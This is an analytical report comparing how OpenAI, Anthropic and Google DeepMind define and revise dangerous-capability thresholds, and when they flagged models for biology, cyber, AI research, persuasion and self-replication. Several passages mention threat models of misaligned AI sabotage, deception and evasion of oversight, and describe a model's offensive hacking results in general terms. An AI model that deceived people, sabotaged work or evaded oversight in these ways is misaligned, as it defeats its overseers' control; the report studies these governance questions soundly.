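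| Google DeepMind CCL, AI acceleration | Developers | Historical rates | Substantially faster AI progress | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind CCL, AI automation | Google | Human team at comparable cost | Full work of "any" AI research team | All the work |
| Google DeepMind TCL, CBRN | Attackers with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Material risk of significant harm | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind TCL, stealth | Nobody | Not stated | Possible loss of human control | Evades basic oversight |

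Anthropic's policy has no cyber or persuasion threshold.

### How bad is severe harm?

The three developers also differ in how specifically they define harm. OpenAI's main framework is the most specific, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, with examples such as threats to human existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Google distinguishes severe from significant harm but gives no figures for either.

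OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to align its practice with Californian and European rules, uses a much lower standard than its main framework. The risks it covers include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and that dollar figure is less than a hundredth of the main framework's. The upper two of its three tiers for biology and cyber still largely repeat the wording of High and Critical, though the cyber tier that corresponds to High adds that the model helps "small organizations".

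The two documents have different purposes, and OpenAI says they may define catastrophic risk differently. Even so, thresholds calculated from a specific amount of harm would be unlikely to be almost the same for standards this far apart. The wording of OpenAI's thresholds therefore gives little indication of how much harm OpenAI would expect from a model that just reaches them.

### Equal capability or equal harm?

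"Equal thresholds" could mean that a model must be equally capable to reach each one, but there is no common scale for comparing capability across domains. It could also mean that a model that just reaches the threshold would cause the same expected harm in every domain. Comparing harm requires only a common measure, such as deaths or money, although the estimates would be very uncertain.

A simple model shows why the two meanings conflict. Let n be the number of attacks that people attempt each year in a domain, s the damage from a successful attack, and Δp the increase in the chance of success that the AI model causes. The additional expected harm per year is

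H = n × Δp × s

If a developer wants every threshold to correspond to the same harm, H*, it must set each one where

Δp = H* / (n × s)

A domain with a larger n × s needs a lower threshold, because a small increase in the chance of success is enough to cause the chosen amount of harm. The table uses invented figures and sets H* at $1 billion a year.

| | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2 | 1,000 |
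| Damage per successful attack | $500 billion | $10 million |
| Increase in success needed for $1 billion of harm | 0.1 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Harm per year if both thresholds require 10 points | $100 billion | $1 billion |

In this example, if the thresholds are set at equal harm, the cyber model can increase attackers' success by 100 times as much as the biological model before a flag appears. If both thresholds were set at an increase of 10 percentage points, the biological model would cause 100 times as much expected harm as the cyber model when it reached its threshold. A developer that cares about harm should accept thresholds that require different levels of capability, so the differences in the previous table are not necessarily mistakes.

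The result depends on both the number of attempts and the damage. With 100,000 cyberattacks a year, the cyber threshold would also fall to 0.1 percentage points. Biology needs the lower threshold only if its greater damage outweighs the greater number of cyberattacks, and nobody knows how many serious biological attempts future models might encourage.

The capability a threshold demands also depends on defences. Google expects that automated cyber defence and changes in society could limit the damage from a stolen model with strong cyber skills, and that social defences could work against manipulation. It considers defences against some CBRN threats difficult to build. If this is right, the same improvement in attackers' abilities would do less damage in cyber than in biology, which is another reason for a lower biological threshold. The capability needed to reach a harm-based threshold can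 also change while its wording stays the same. If software makers repair flaws faster, a model may need more cyber capability to cause the same harm.

AI research fits this model poorly because harm can occur without anyone attempting an attack. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI worries that new capabilities and risks could appear faster than people can identify and control them. The harm would come through other domains or through loss of control over the AI system. A developer could still try to estimate that harm, but would have no obvious n or s to start from.

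If every threshold corresponded to the same expected harm, and developers used equal margins and tested promptly, flags would appear in the order in which the domains became dangerous, though still not in the order in which models became capable. Google DeepMind's definitions come closest to this design, but they give no figure for severe harm, so nobody outside the company can check whether its thresholds correspond to equal expected harm.

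### Are the biological thresholds the lowest?

Biology thresholds probably demand less capability than those in other domains. In biology, OpenAI and Anthropic both have a threshold that a model can reach by helping people with modest training, without carrying out the work itself. OpenAI's High level in cyber emphasises automation, and Anthropic's AI research threshold involves replacing its researchers or doubling the pace of progress. Google DeepMind has added a lower level for CBRN but not for cyber or manipulation. These differences are consistent with the equal-harm argument if biological attacks are by far the most damaging.

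However, a model needs more capability to help a novice make a known weapon than to give an expert limited help. An expert can fill gaps in the model's advice and notice its mistakes, but a novice may need a complete explanation and help when an experiment fails. OpenAI places a model that "lowers barriers to experts" in its lowest CBRN tier, and one that enables novices to create known threats in the tier above. Enabling an expert to develop a new weapon requires more capability than either.

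Work in biology also has to produce a physical result. A cyber model can try an exploit, see that it fails and try again within minutes, whereas a model assisting in a laboratory depends on what the user notices and reports, and has fewer chances to correct itself. The autonomy column of the comparison table does not reflect this difficulty, because a model that only assists may still need a great deal of practical knowledge.

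Some thresholds outside biology may be lower. Anthropic has one for misaligned AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. These systems need only "moderate capacity" to act independently and deceive people, if they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Since use and access count as well as capability, a model could reach this threshold without becoming more capable if a company gives it more responsibility. Google DeepMind's TCL for stealth is also modest, because a model reaches it when the company cannot rule out a significant loss of human control.

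OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement is another candidate. It requires a model to match a mid-career engineer, while the biology threshold requires it to help a novice. The engineer is much more skilled than the novice, but that doesn't show which threshold demands more capability. A model could be a useful engineering assistant before it could guide a novice through making a weapon, or the reverse.

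Google DeepMind's CCLs are even harder to rank because they don't specify how capable a model must be. "Expected harm at severe scale" is ambiguous. A 1 percent chance of an attack that costs $500 billion is a chance of severe harm, but its expected cost is $5 billion. A model that creates this risk might reach the CCL under one reading but not the other. The CCLs for CBRN and cyber could require very different levels of capability, but their wording doesn't show which requires more.

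The best-supported ranking therefore covers only autonomy, which OpenAI's biological thresholds require less of than its cyber thresholds at both High and Critical. The biological thresholds may require at least as much knowledge. If they are also less demanding overall, then biology's earlier flag at High doesn't show that biology was ahead. At Critical, the same assumption would suggest that cyber was ahead in September 2026, when OpenAI found that Astra met the cyber threshold but treated it as only High in biology. That inference also requires that OpenAI tested both domains equally well and used equal margins.

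## What happens to the order when a threshold is missing, dropped or rewritten?

When a developer rewrites a threshold, it changes which flags are possible without changing what its models can do. Each revision is therefore a natural experiment on the wording. Nobody applied the old wording to the later models, though, so the flags it would have produced have to be estimated from test results and the developers' own remarks.

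### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

Anthropic stopped short of setting a cyber threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force from May 2025 until February 2026. Instead, it placed cyber operations under "ongoing assessment", the only capability on that list. The entry covered the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for instance by finding new chains of zero-day exploits. Its reason was that defenders could use the same skills, so evidence might later show that stronger safeguards were unnecessary. Anthropic planned to decide in a future version, and until then would consider restricting access to models with advanced cyber skills or releasing them in phases.

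The threshold table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no entry for cyber. Two months later, in April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, giving it only to selected organisations so that they could secure important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept the model from general release until it had built the safeguards for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5 but blocks more requests. Version 2.2 of the policy, which still listed cyber, had suggested this kind of phased release.

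If the 2025 description had been a threshold, Mythos Preview would very probably have reached it, because the model completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Anthropic would then have raised a cyber flag by April 2026, eleven months after its biology flag and seven months before its AI research flag. An earlier model might have reached it too, because "enhance" is a weaker requirement than "automate". Without that threshold, a count of Anthropic's flags includes only biology and AI research.

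On 30 November 2026, Anthropic postponed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Chief executive Dario Amodei said the company could wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. This delay is a stronger measure than many flags have led to, but it would not appear in a list of thresholds reached.

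Anthropic published its criteria for choosing threat models in its February 2026 risk report. It wants to study a few risks closely instead of many superficially, and it prioritizes those that are both potentially very damaging and likely. AI must also have a clear role in creating the risk, beyond what other technologies already contribute. Attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past rank lower unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that pattern. Anthropic also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and how much early warning there would be, because the case for prevention is stronger when there is less warning.

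Cyber easily meets the condition about AI's role. It meets the one about warning less well, because attacks happen constantly and defenders usually see small ones before large ones. It may also not meet the one about damage, since Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as the destabilisation of global systems. But the comparison with history doesn't favour biology over cyber. Biological attacks have been far rarer than cyberattacks, and biology qualifies only because Anthropic expects AI to change that. After Mythos Preview, one could make the same argument for cyber.

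The criteria therefore don't settle the matter without an estimate of expected damage. Anthropic says it sometimes makes rough estimates and sometimes reasons informally. Mowshowitz, reviewing the company's August report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), calls it "odd, even now" to leave cyber out of the core threat models. He understands the argument that cyber isn't catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with it in practice. The August report already does so in part. As ai.rud.is points out, Anthropic defines a successful attempt to copy one of its models partly by improvement on tests it considers high-risk, which include offensive cyber skills, coding and biology.

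### Persuasion: dropped by one developer, added by another

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated persuasion on the same four-step scale as its other risks. A model rated medium was about as persuasive as an ordinary person, such as a typical journalist. A model rated high was as persuasive as someone who brings about nationwide change, and one rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. GPT-4o's medium rating in August 2024, the earliest entry in the record, therefore required it to be only as persuasive as an average article.

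In April 2025, OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework. It said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. These measures respond to how people use a product, so they don't take effect when a model becomes more persuasive.

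OpenAI's new conditions for tracking a risk help explain the removal. They require the harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy, and a propaganda campaign usually takes weeks, which gives other people time to notice and respond. The argument is weaker when the manipulation happens just before an election, because there may be no time to respond and voters cannot take back their votes.

Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind made the opposite choice and added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation to its framework, building on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people. Anthropic had left persuasion out. In a footnote to version 2.2, it recognised the risk from highly persuasive models but called the capability "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. Google DeepMind faced the same lack of understanding but added a threshold anyway, calling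 it exploratory.

Three companies with models of broadly similar ability had three different policies on persuasion in the same year because they disagreed about what a threshold is for. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework mentions manipulation again but doesn't give it the capability tiers that biology and cyber have, so a model can become much more persuasive without reaching any of the framework's levels.

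Under the 2023 wording, o3 would almost certainly have received at least a Medium rating for persuasion in April 2025, because GPT-4o already had one and o3 was the stronger model. It is harder to estimate whether any later model would have reached High. Researchers can use a survey to compare a model's article with a journalist's, but persuasion experiments measure changes in individual opinions, and there is no agreed way to estimate influence over a country from those changes. If OpenAI had kept the category, persuasion might still have had no High flag by late 2026, or it might have had one before cyber. The absence of persuasion flags after April 2025 is not evidence for either outcome.

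### Self-replication: from threshold to checkpoint

Anthropic's first policy treated "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a reason to apply ASL-3. In October 2024, the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare safeguards faster, but would no longer automatically apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic explains in the policy's list of changes that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not call for ASL-3.

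The checkpoint was the ability to complete a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. The tests for the original threshold targeted tasks of the same length, according to Anthropic's log of policy updates, so METR's time horizons offer a way to estimate when a flag would have appeared. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of just under five hours, well within that range. On this measure, Anthropic would have raised an autonomy flag by late 2025, between its biology flag in May and OpenAI's first High flag for cyber in February 2026.

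It might have come sooner still, because the first policy also required a safety margin. Tests were meant to give warning while a model was still a factor of six short of the threshold in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic later estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes

ln 6 / ln 35 ≈ 0.5 years

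A flag raised half a year before late 2025 would have come at about the same time as the biology flag for Claude Opus 4. This estimate is rough because METR's figure for Opus 4.5 is imprecise and completing half of the tasks isn't the same as completing them reliably. Anthropic also had trouble establishing the margin, and admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to do so.

The October 2024 revision removed the fixed margin and required full testing after six months of accumulated improvements to a model instead of three. Anthropic said that the science of testing could not support a precise margin and that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. But a narrower margin and less frequent tests can each delay a flag, even when the threshold is unchanged.

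### Four versions of the AI research threshold

Anthropic rewrote its AI research threshold three times between February and July 2026. The table compares the texts.

| Version | In force from | Automation | Acceleration | Baseline for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 | March 2025 | All the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | Two years of progress in one | Average pace, 2018 to 2024 |
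| 3.0 | February 2026 | No separate test | A model "could compress" two years of progress into one | Pace of 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | All of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Double the pace, which "could lead" to more acceleration | Pace expected without much AI help |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | As in 3.1 | Double the pace, which "seems likely to lead" to more acceleration | Expected pace and fastest sustained past pace, both without much AI help |

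In versions 2.1 and 2.2, automation (AI R&D-4) and acceleration (AI R&D-5) were separate thresholds. Version 3.0 dropped AI R&D-4. A model could reach that threshold by replacing one junior researcher, but the automation test that Anthropic introduced in April requires a model to replace the entire research staff.

Claude Opus 4.6 went from a borderline case to one clearly below the threshold when Anthropic changed the threshold's wording in February 2026. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that the model did not reach AI R&D-4, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the threshold two weeks later. The first risk report under the new policy, issued the same month, found the same model "far from being able to fully automate" the work needed for research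 in key domains.

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as over a threshold if it could not show that the model was below it. Anthropic probably could not have shown this for its next major model, Mythos Preview, since Mowshowitz describes the improvement from Opus 4.6 as equivalent to several release cycles. Under the old wording, Anthropic would therefore probably have raised a precautionary AI research flag in April 2026, about seven months before it did. It is less certain that Anthropic would have determined that Mythos Preview had reached the threshold, because full automation of even a junior job is a demanding standard.

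Dropping the threshold changed the public record of flags more than the safeguards, because that flag would have had modest consequences. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already applied because of biological risks, and a written case that the company had identified and reduced the risks from misaligned models. Anthropic had also been committed since the launch of Opus 4.5 to publishing sabotage risk reports for all clearly more capable models.

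The effect of version 3.1 is less clear. Anthropic called its two changes "minor" in the update log, but wrote in the policy's list of changes that the new AI research definition involved "some substantive changes". One of these specified that doubling the pace meant doubling progress. Readers could have taken version 3.0 to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is probably easier and would have produced an earlier flag.

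The baseline also changed, from a fixed historical average to the pace of progress that Anthropic would expect without AI help, which has to be estimated again each time. This matters more than the change in the figures. Version 2.2 put average growth in effective compute at about 35-fold a year, combining 4.2 times more computing power, a 2.8-fold improvement in algorithms and a threefold gain from improvements after training. Two years of such progress in one would be 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. The corresponding figure in version 3.1 is 81-fold, but it is only an example and leaves out improvements after training, so it doesn't show that the threshold became easier to reach.

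Version 3.4 is the clearest case, because its acceleration test keeps the condition from version 3.1 and adds to it. Suppose progress without AI help would have slowed to threefold a year, and the fastest sustained pace in the past was ninefold. A year of ninefold progress is double the expected pace, because it fits two years of threefold progress into one (3 × 3), so it could meet version 3.1. Under version 3.4, progress would also have to be double the fastest past pace, or 81-fold in a year (9 × 9). Further acceleration must also seem likely, whereas before it only had to be possible. Any pace that meets the version 3.4 test also meets the version 3.1 test, so this revision could delay a flag but could not bring one forward.

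The stricter wording took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the models that METR thinks may already have crossed the early warning threshold. If those models were borderline under that wording, the case for flagging them would have been at least as strong under the April wording.

### The rewritten weapons thresholds

Anthropic also changed its weapons thresholds, with less predictable effects. In the 2025 policy, the higher threshold concerned state programmes with moderate resources. A model reached it if it could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team, whether by designing new weapons or by greatly speeding up existing work.

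Version 3.0 applied the threshold to any "threat actors", such as expert-backed teams, rather than to state programmes, and required weapons that could cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The May 2026 revision lowered the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19 or worse. It also narrowed the kind of help that counts, from "significantly" helping a team to replacing the rare specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit.

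The change from the February wording to the May wording could have made a flag appear earlier or later, because neither wording is stricter in every case. A model that helped experts work much faster without replacing a specialist could have met only the February wording, while one that replaced a specialist in making a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 could have met only the May wording. Mowshowitz thinks replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

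The lower weapons threshold, which produced the first flag with stronger safeguards, became narrower in February 2026. The detailed wording in version 2.2 covered significant help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so help with one step could be enough. Since version 3.0, the threshold has covered only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and the user must be able both to acquire and to deploy them. Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 for biology in May 2025 under the earlier wording, which was easier to meet. Under the current wording, the flag might have come later.

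### Were thresholds refined, or moved out of the way?

Anthropic presents its revisions as corrections made while it learned more about the threats. A less charitable reading is that it moved thresholds because its models were about to reach them. If so, changes should come when a model is close to a threshold, and should make that threshold harder to reach. If developers are simply learning, changes should also come when no model is close, and should sometimes make flags more likely.

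The self-replication change fits the first reading. By METR's estimates, Anthropic's best model in October 2024 had a time horizon of under half an hour, far short of two to eight hours, so the company had no imminent flag to avoid. In the same revision, Anthropic also added its first AI research threshold, which made a new flag possible. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold did the same.

The AI research revisions of 2026 fit the second reading better. Two weeks after saying that the entry-level threshold was becoming hard to rule out, Anthropic replaced it with one it could easily rule out. It tightened the acceleration test four months before declaring it met. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from May 2026, METR, an outside reviewer, found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very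 low".

But timing alone doesn't prove the motive. The employee who led the work on version 3.0 had been pushing for a new policy for about a year, starting long before Opus 4.6. Anthropic's tests had also stopped working well. In its August report, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". And Anthropic did eventually declare the stricter threshold met, even though it found that no released model had reached it. A company determined to avoid a flag could have used that finding to delay the declaration.

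Both readings can be true. Developers often discover that a threshold is badly drawn only when a model comes close enough to it that they have to make a decision. They also have the most to gain from changing it then, so even an honest correction will tend to look convenient. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to alter or ignore a threshold that a model crosses harmlessly, and to treat a dangerous model as having crossed one even when it technically hasn't. Anthropic's handling of its entry-level research threshold is a plausible example of the first, and its restriction of Mythos Preview is a plausible example of the second. Mowshowitz would still prefer companies to honour a threshold when crossing it seems harmless, because people rushing to release a model can easily find reasons why the crossing shouldn't count.

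Version 3.0 also changed what a flag commits Anthropic to. Under the first policy, the company had to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that it is better to be honest about such constraints than to make commitments that a company will not keep. A flag that no longer threatens to stop development is also easier to raise, so the November declaration may have been easier to make than it would have been under the 2025 policy.

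The effect on the dates is the same whatever the motives were. If Anthropic had used its 2023 autonomy threshold, its 2025 AI research threshold and a cyber threshold based on its 2025 description, it would probably have flagged biology and autonomy in 2025, in an uncertain order. It would then probably have flagged cyber and AI research together around April 2026. Biology would still have come before cyber, but the seven months between Mythos Preview's restriction and the AI research flag would have disappeared.

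## Does "cannot rule it out" count as reaching a threshold?

The wording of a threshold defines what a model must be able to do, but the developer decides how much evidence it needs before raising a flag. Most flags in the record are precautionary, raised because the developer could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. If those flags don't count, biology was no longer the first risk area to be flagged, and OpenAI's record contains no biology flags.

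### Tests that can clear a model but not convict it

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out evaluations, which can only show that a model has not crossed a capability threshold, from rule-in evaluations, which can show that it has. Rule-in evaluations are much harder to run because they typically involve trials with human participants, and most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out evaluations.

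OpenAI's tests have the same limitation. In its May 2026 governance framework, OpenAI wrote of rule-out tests that "passing them does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached". OpenAI has still treated models as having reached a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had.

A little probability shows how much a pass is worth. Let p be the chance, before testing, that a model is above the threshold. Suppose every model above the threshold passes the test, and a share f of the models below it pass too. A model that fails must be below. For a model that passes, the chance of being above is

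p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If p is 20 percent and f is 30 percent, a pass raises the chance to 45 percent. If f is 90 percent, a pass raises it only to 22 percent. Once every model below the threshold passes, the chance stays at 20 percent and the test provides no information. Researchers call such a test saturated.

Anthropic's virology test had reached this point by May 2025. The test consists of questions about laboratory problems, some with images, and Anthropic set its warning mark at 22.1 percent, the average score of human experts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten that mark, although Anthropic had cleared the model for release under ordinary safeguards. OpenAI uses questions from the same source with a mark of 31 percent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 56 percent.

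When a test saturates, the developer can build a harder one, run a rule-in study or rely on judgment. If it does none of these, every later model gets the same flag. This has largely happened with OpenAI's biology flag. When OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in August 2025, it used nearly the same words as it had for ChatGPT agent a month earlier. It still called the classification precautionary when it released Astra in September 2026.

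### Biology: flags without proof

Anthropic chose stronger safeguards for its next top model, Claude Opus 4, before it had finished testing the model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company made this decision after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7 because it wanted to be ready early and expected to need practice. It would apply the safeguards even if it had not yet determined that the new model needed them. The tests then did not rule out that Opus 4 needed them.

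In one of those tests, a controlled trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

The control group scored 25 percent on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. It calculated an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4, which was within the acceptable range. Every participant also made at least one error that would have caused the plan to fail. Anthropic nevertheless considered the result too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

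The size of the trial helps explain that caution. Anthropic reports a margin of 13 percentage points on both the control score and the Opus 4 score. If both averages were off by that much in opposite directions, the uplift could be as low as 50/38, about 1.3, which is comfortably acceptable, or as high as 76/12, about 6.3, which is beyond the danger mark.

The trial also could not realistically have shown that the model was dangerous. The fivefold threshold was unreachable, and Anthropic's alternative was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, reaching it would have required a score of 105 percent.

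Other tests gave mixed results. Anthropic gave the models long virology tasks, on which a score below 50 percent would rule out the threshold and a score above 80 percent would count towards ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one task and 72 percent on the other. Deloitte's specialists found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

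Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 percent on the same virology tasks, which put it in the middle zone where Anthropic requires further evaluation. Anthropic still ruled out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 because its results elsewhere were weaker. "Cannot rule out" is therefore a judgment about all the evidence, and two models that both miss the rule-out mark can receive different determinations.

When it released Opus 4, Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if further study showed that the model was below the threshold. The decision to apply the protections prompted Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, to ask whether developers' biological tests measure the risk of amateurs making weapons.

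OpenAI's first High flag for biology, two months later, was just as tentative. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. An employee quoted by Fortune (2025) couldn't say for sure that the model had this ability but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards.

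By September 2026, OpenAI's models were much more capable, but its evidence had barely improved. The table gives Astra's scores, taken from OpenAI's system card, on the four tests for the High level. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, so it also calculates a score that counts refusals as correct answers.

| Test | Warning score | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
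|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra exceeded the warning score for hands-on knowledge only because of the refusals. It answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused, or only partly answered, another 16. OpenAI believes that this test and the one on unpublished protocols may be saturated and is considering retiring both. The virology result is therefore the only one of Astra's three passes that comes from a test OpenAI doesn't suspect is saturated, and Anthropic had already declared its own version of that test saturated in 2025.

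OpenAI ran four tests for the Critical level in biology, and Astra fell short on all of them. In one, it had to predict how well bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of different mammals. It scored 0.42 and a version without safety training scored 0.45, both below the provisional mark of 0.75. These tests can still be used to rule out the Critical level because models fail them.

### Cyber: from precaution to confirmation

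In November 2025, OpenAI placed its programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cyber but expected capabilities to keep rising rapidly. The High flag came three months later, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the decision. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose a test for each skill and regarded passing all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for High.

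GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It improved most clearly on Cyber Range, in which a model attacks a simulated network, completing 12 of 15 scenarios compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. The two models did equally well on a set of professional hacking challenges. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 percent. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough, so a fairly small improvement in consistency may have contributed to the decision on GPT-5.3-Codex.

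There were good reasons not to treat the three passes as proof. The simulated networks were tidier than real ones and had no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the long, multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench when Irregular, a security company, tested it for OpenAI.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful on the day of the release. In a post, he called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), while the company's own announcement described the classification as a precaution. Similarly, OpenAI begins the dangerous capabilities section of the Astra system card by stating that Astra reaches High in biology, and only the detailed discussion makes clear that this is precautionary. Anyone who compiles a list of flags from summaries and posts will count some precautionary flags as confirmed.

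OpenAI required stronger evidence to flag a model for cyber than for biology. A model had to pass all three cyber tests to be flagged, but Astra received a biology flag after passing three of four tests. Astra failed the test on published protocols, as did GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI also treated as High in biology. If OpenAI had required a pass on every biology test, it would have flagged neither model.

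The difference may be justified. Each cyber test covers a skill that OpenAI found in every severe incident it studied, so failing any one of them is informative. The biology tests overlap, and a model that fails to spot errors in published protocols might still help a novice in other ways. But under these rules, a precautionary flag in biology required less complete evidence than one in cyber.

Astra's cyber flag also began as a precaution. OpenAI raised it in August after only a few days of preliminary tests, then spent more than three weeks collecting evidence on whether Astra had reached the level.

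The most important evidence came from letting Astra attack real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could run up to 64 subagents, copies of the model that work on parts of a task. Astra broke into a browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

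These experiments come close to a rule-in evaluation because Astra did the kind of thing the Critical threshold describes. Irregular's results were also much stronger than in February. Astra solved 9 of 10 challenges on CyScenarioBench at least once, and 86 of 226 tasks involving real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of those 226 tasks.

Irregular nevertheless saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. These results are hard to reconcile with the wording of the Critical threshold, though OpenAI and Irregular may have tested different targets or meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI gave more weight to its own experiments. When it released Astra on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as meeting the Critical threshold, without the earlier reservation.

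A developer can confirm a cyber flag by giving a model real software to attack and reporting the flaws to the software's makers. Biology has no equally direct test, because even a good laboratory study has to use a harmless substitute, and the result may not carry over. Confirmed flags will therefore tend to appear sooner in cyber than in biology, even if models cross both thresholds at the same time.

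### AI research: a failed rule-out without a flag

Anthropic handled a failed rule-out very differently with Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2025, Anthropic could still clear Claude Opus 4 with its AI research tests. Opus 4 scored 0.355 on a set of research tasks with a limit of 0.6, and none of the four researchers who tried the model thought it could replace a junior colleague. But by February 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026), Opus 4.6 had "roughly reached" the limits Anthropic had set for a straightforward rule-out.

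In 2025, a model could be flagged for biology once its developer could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold. For AI research, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, then defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It relied mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees.

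METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined that survey in detail. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Even a unanimous "Unlikely" would have offered little reassurance, because all 16 people could have thought the chance was 40 percent.

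Five of the 16 didn't choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't follow up in the same way with people whose answers implied low risk. METR found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that employees may be more reluctant to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey.

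One of the five participants never directly answered the question. Anthropic still reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a "no". The survey's introduction may also have influenced participants, since it presented the exercise as a way to rule the threshold in or out and asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

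METR also had a broader objection. A model that can't replace a researcher might still run all the experiments while people choose the direction, which could speed up AI progress dramatically. A survey about full replacement would miss this.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, largely because of evidence that Anthropic's report didn't contain. This evidence included METR's own tests and months of use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. Anthropic's determination was probably correct, but Anthropic had not shown this at the time.

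Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed that Anthropic could release the model under ASL-3 but thought the system for making such decisions "has broken down". He added that every other company's system was worse.

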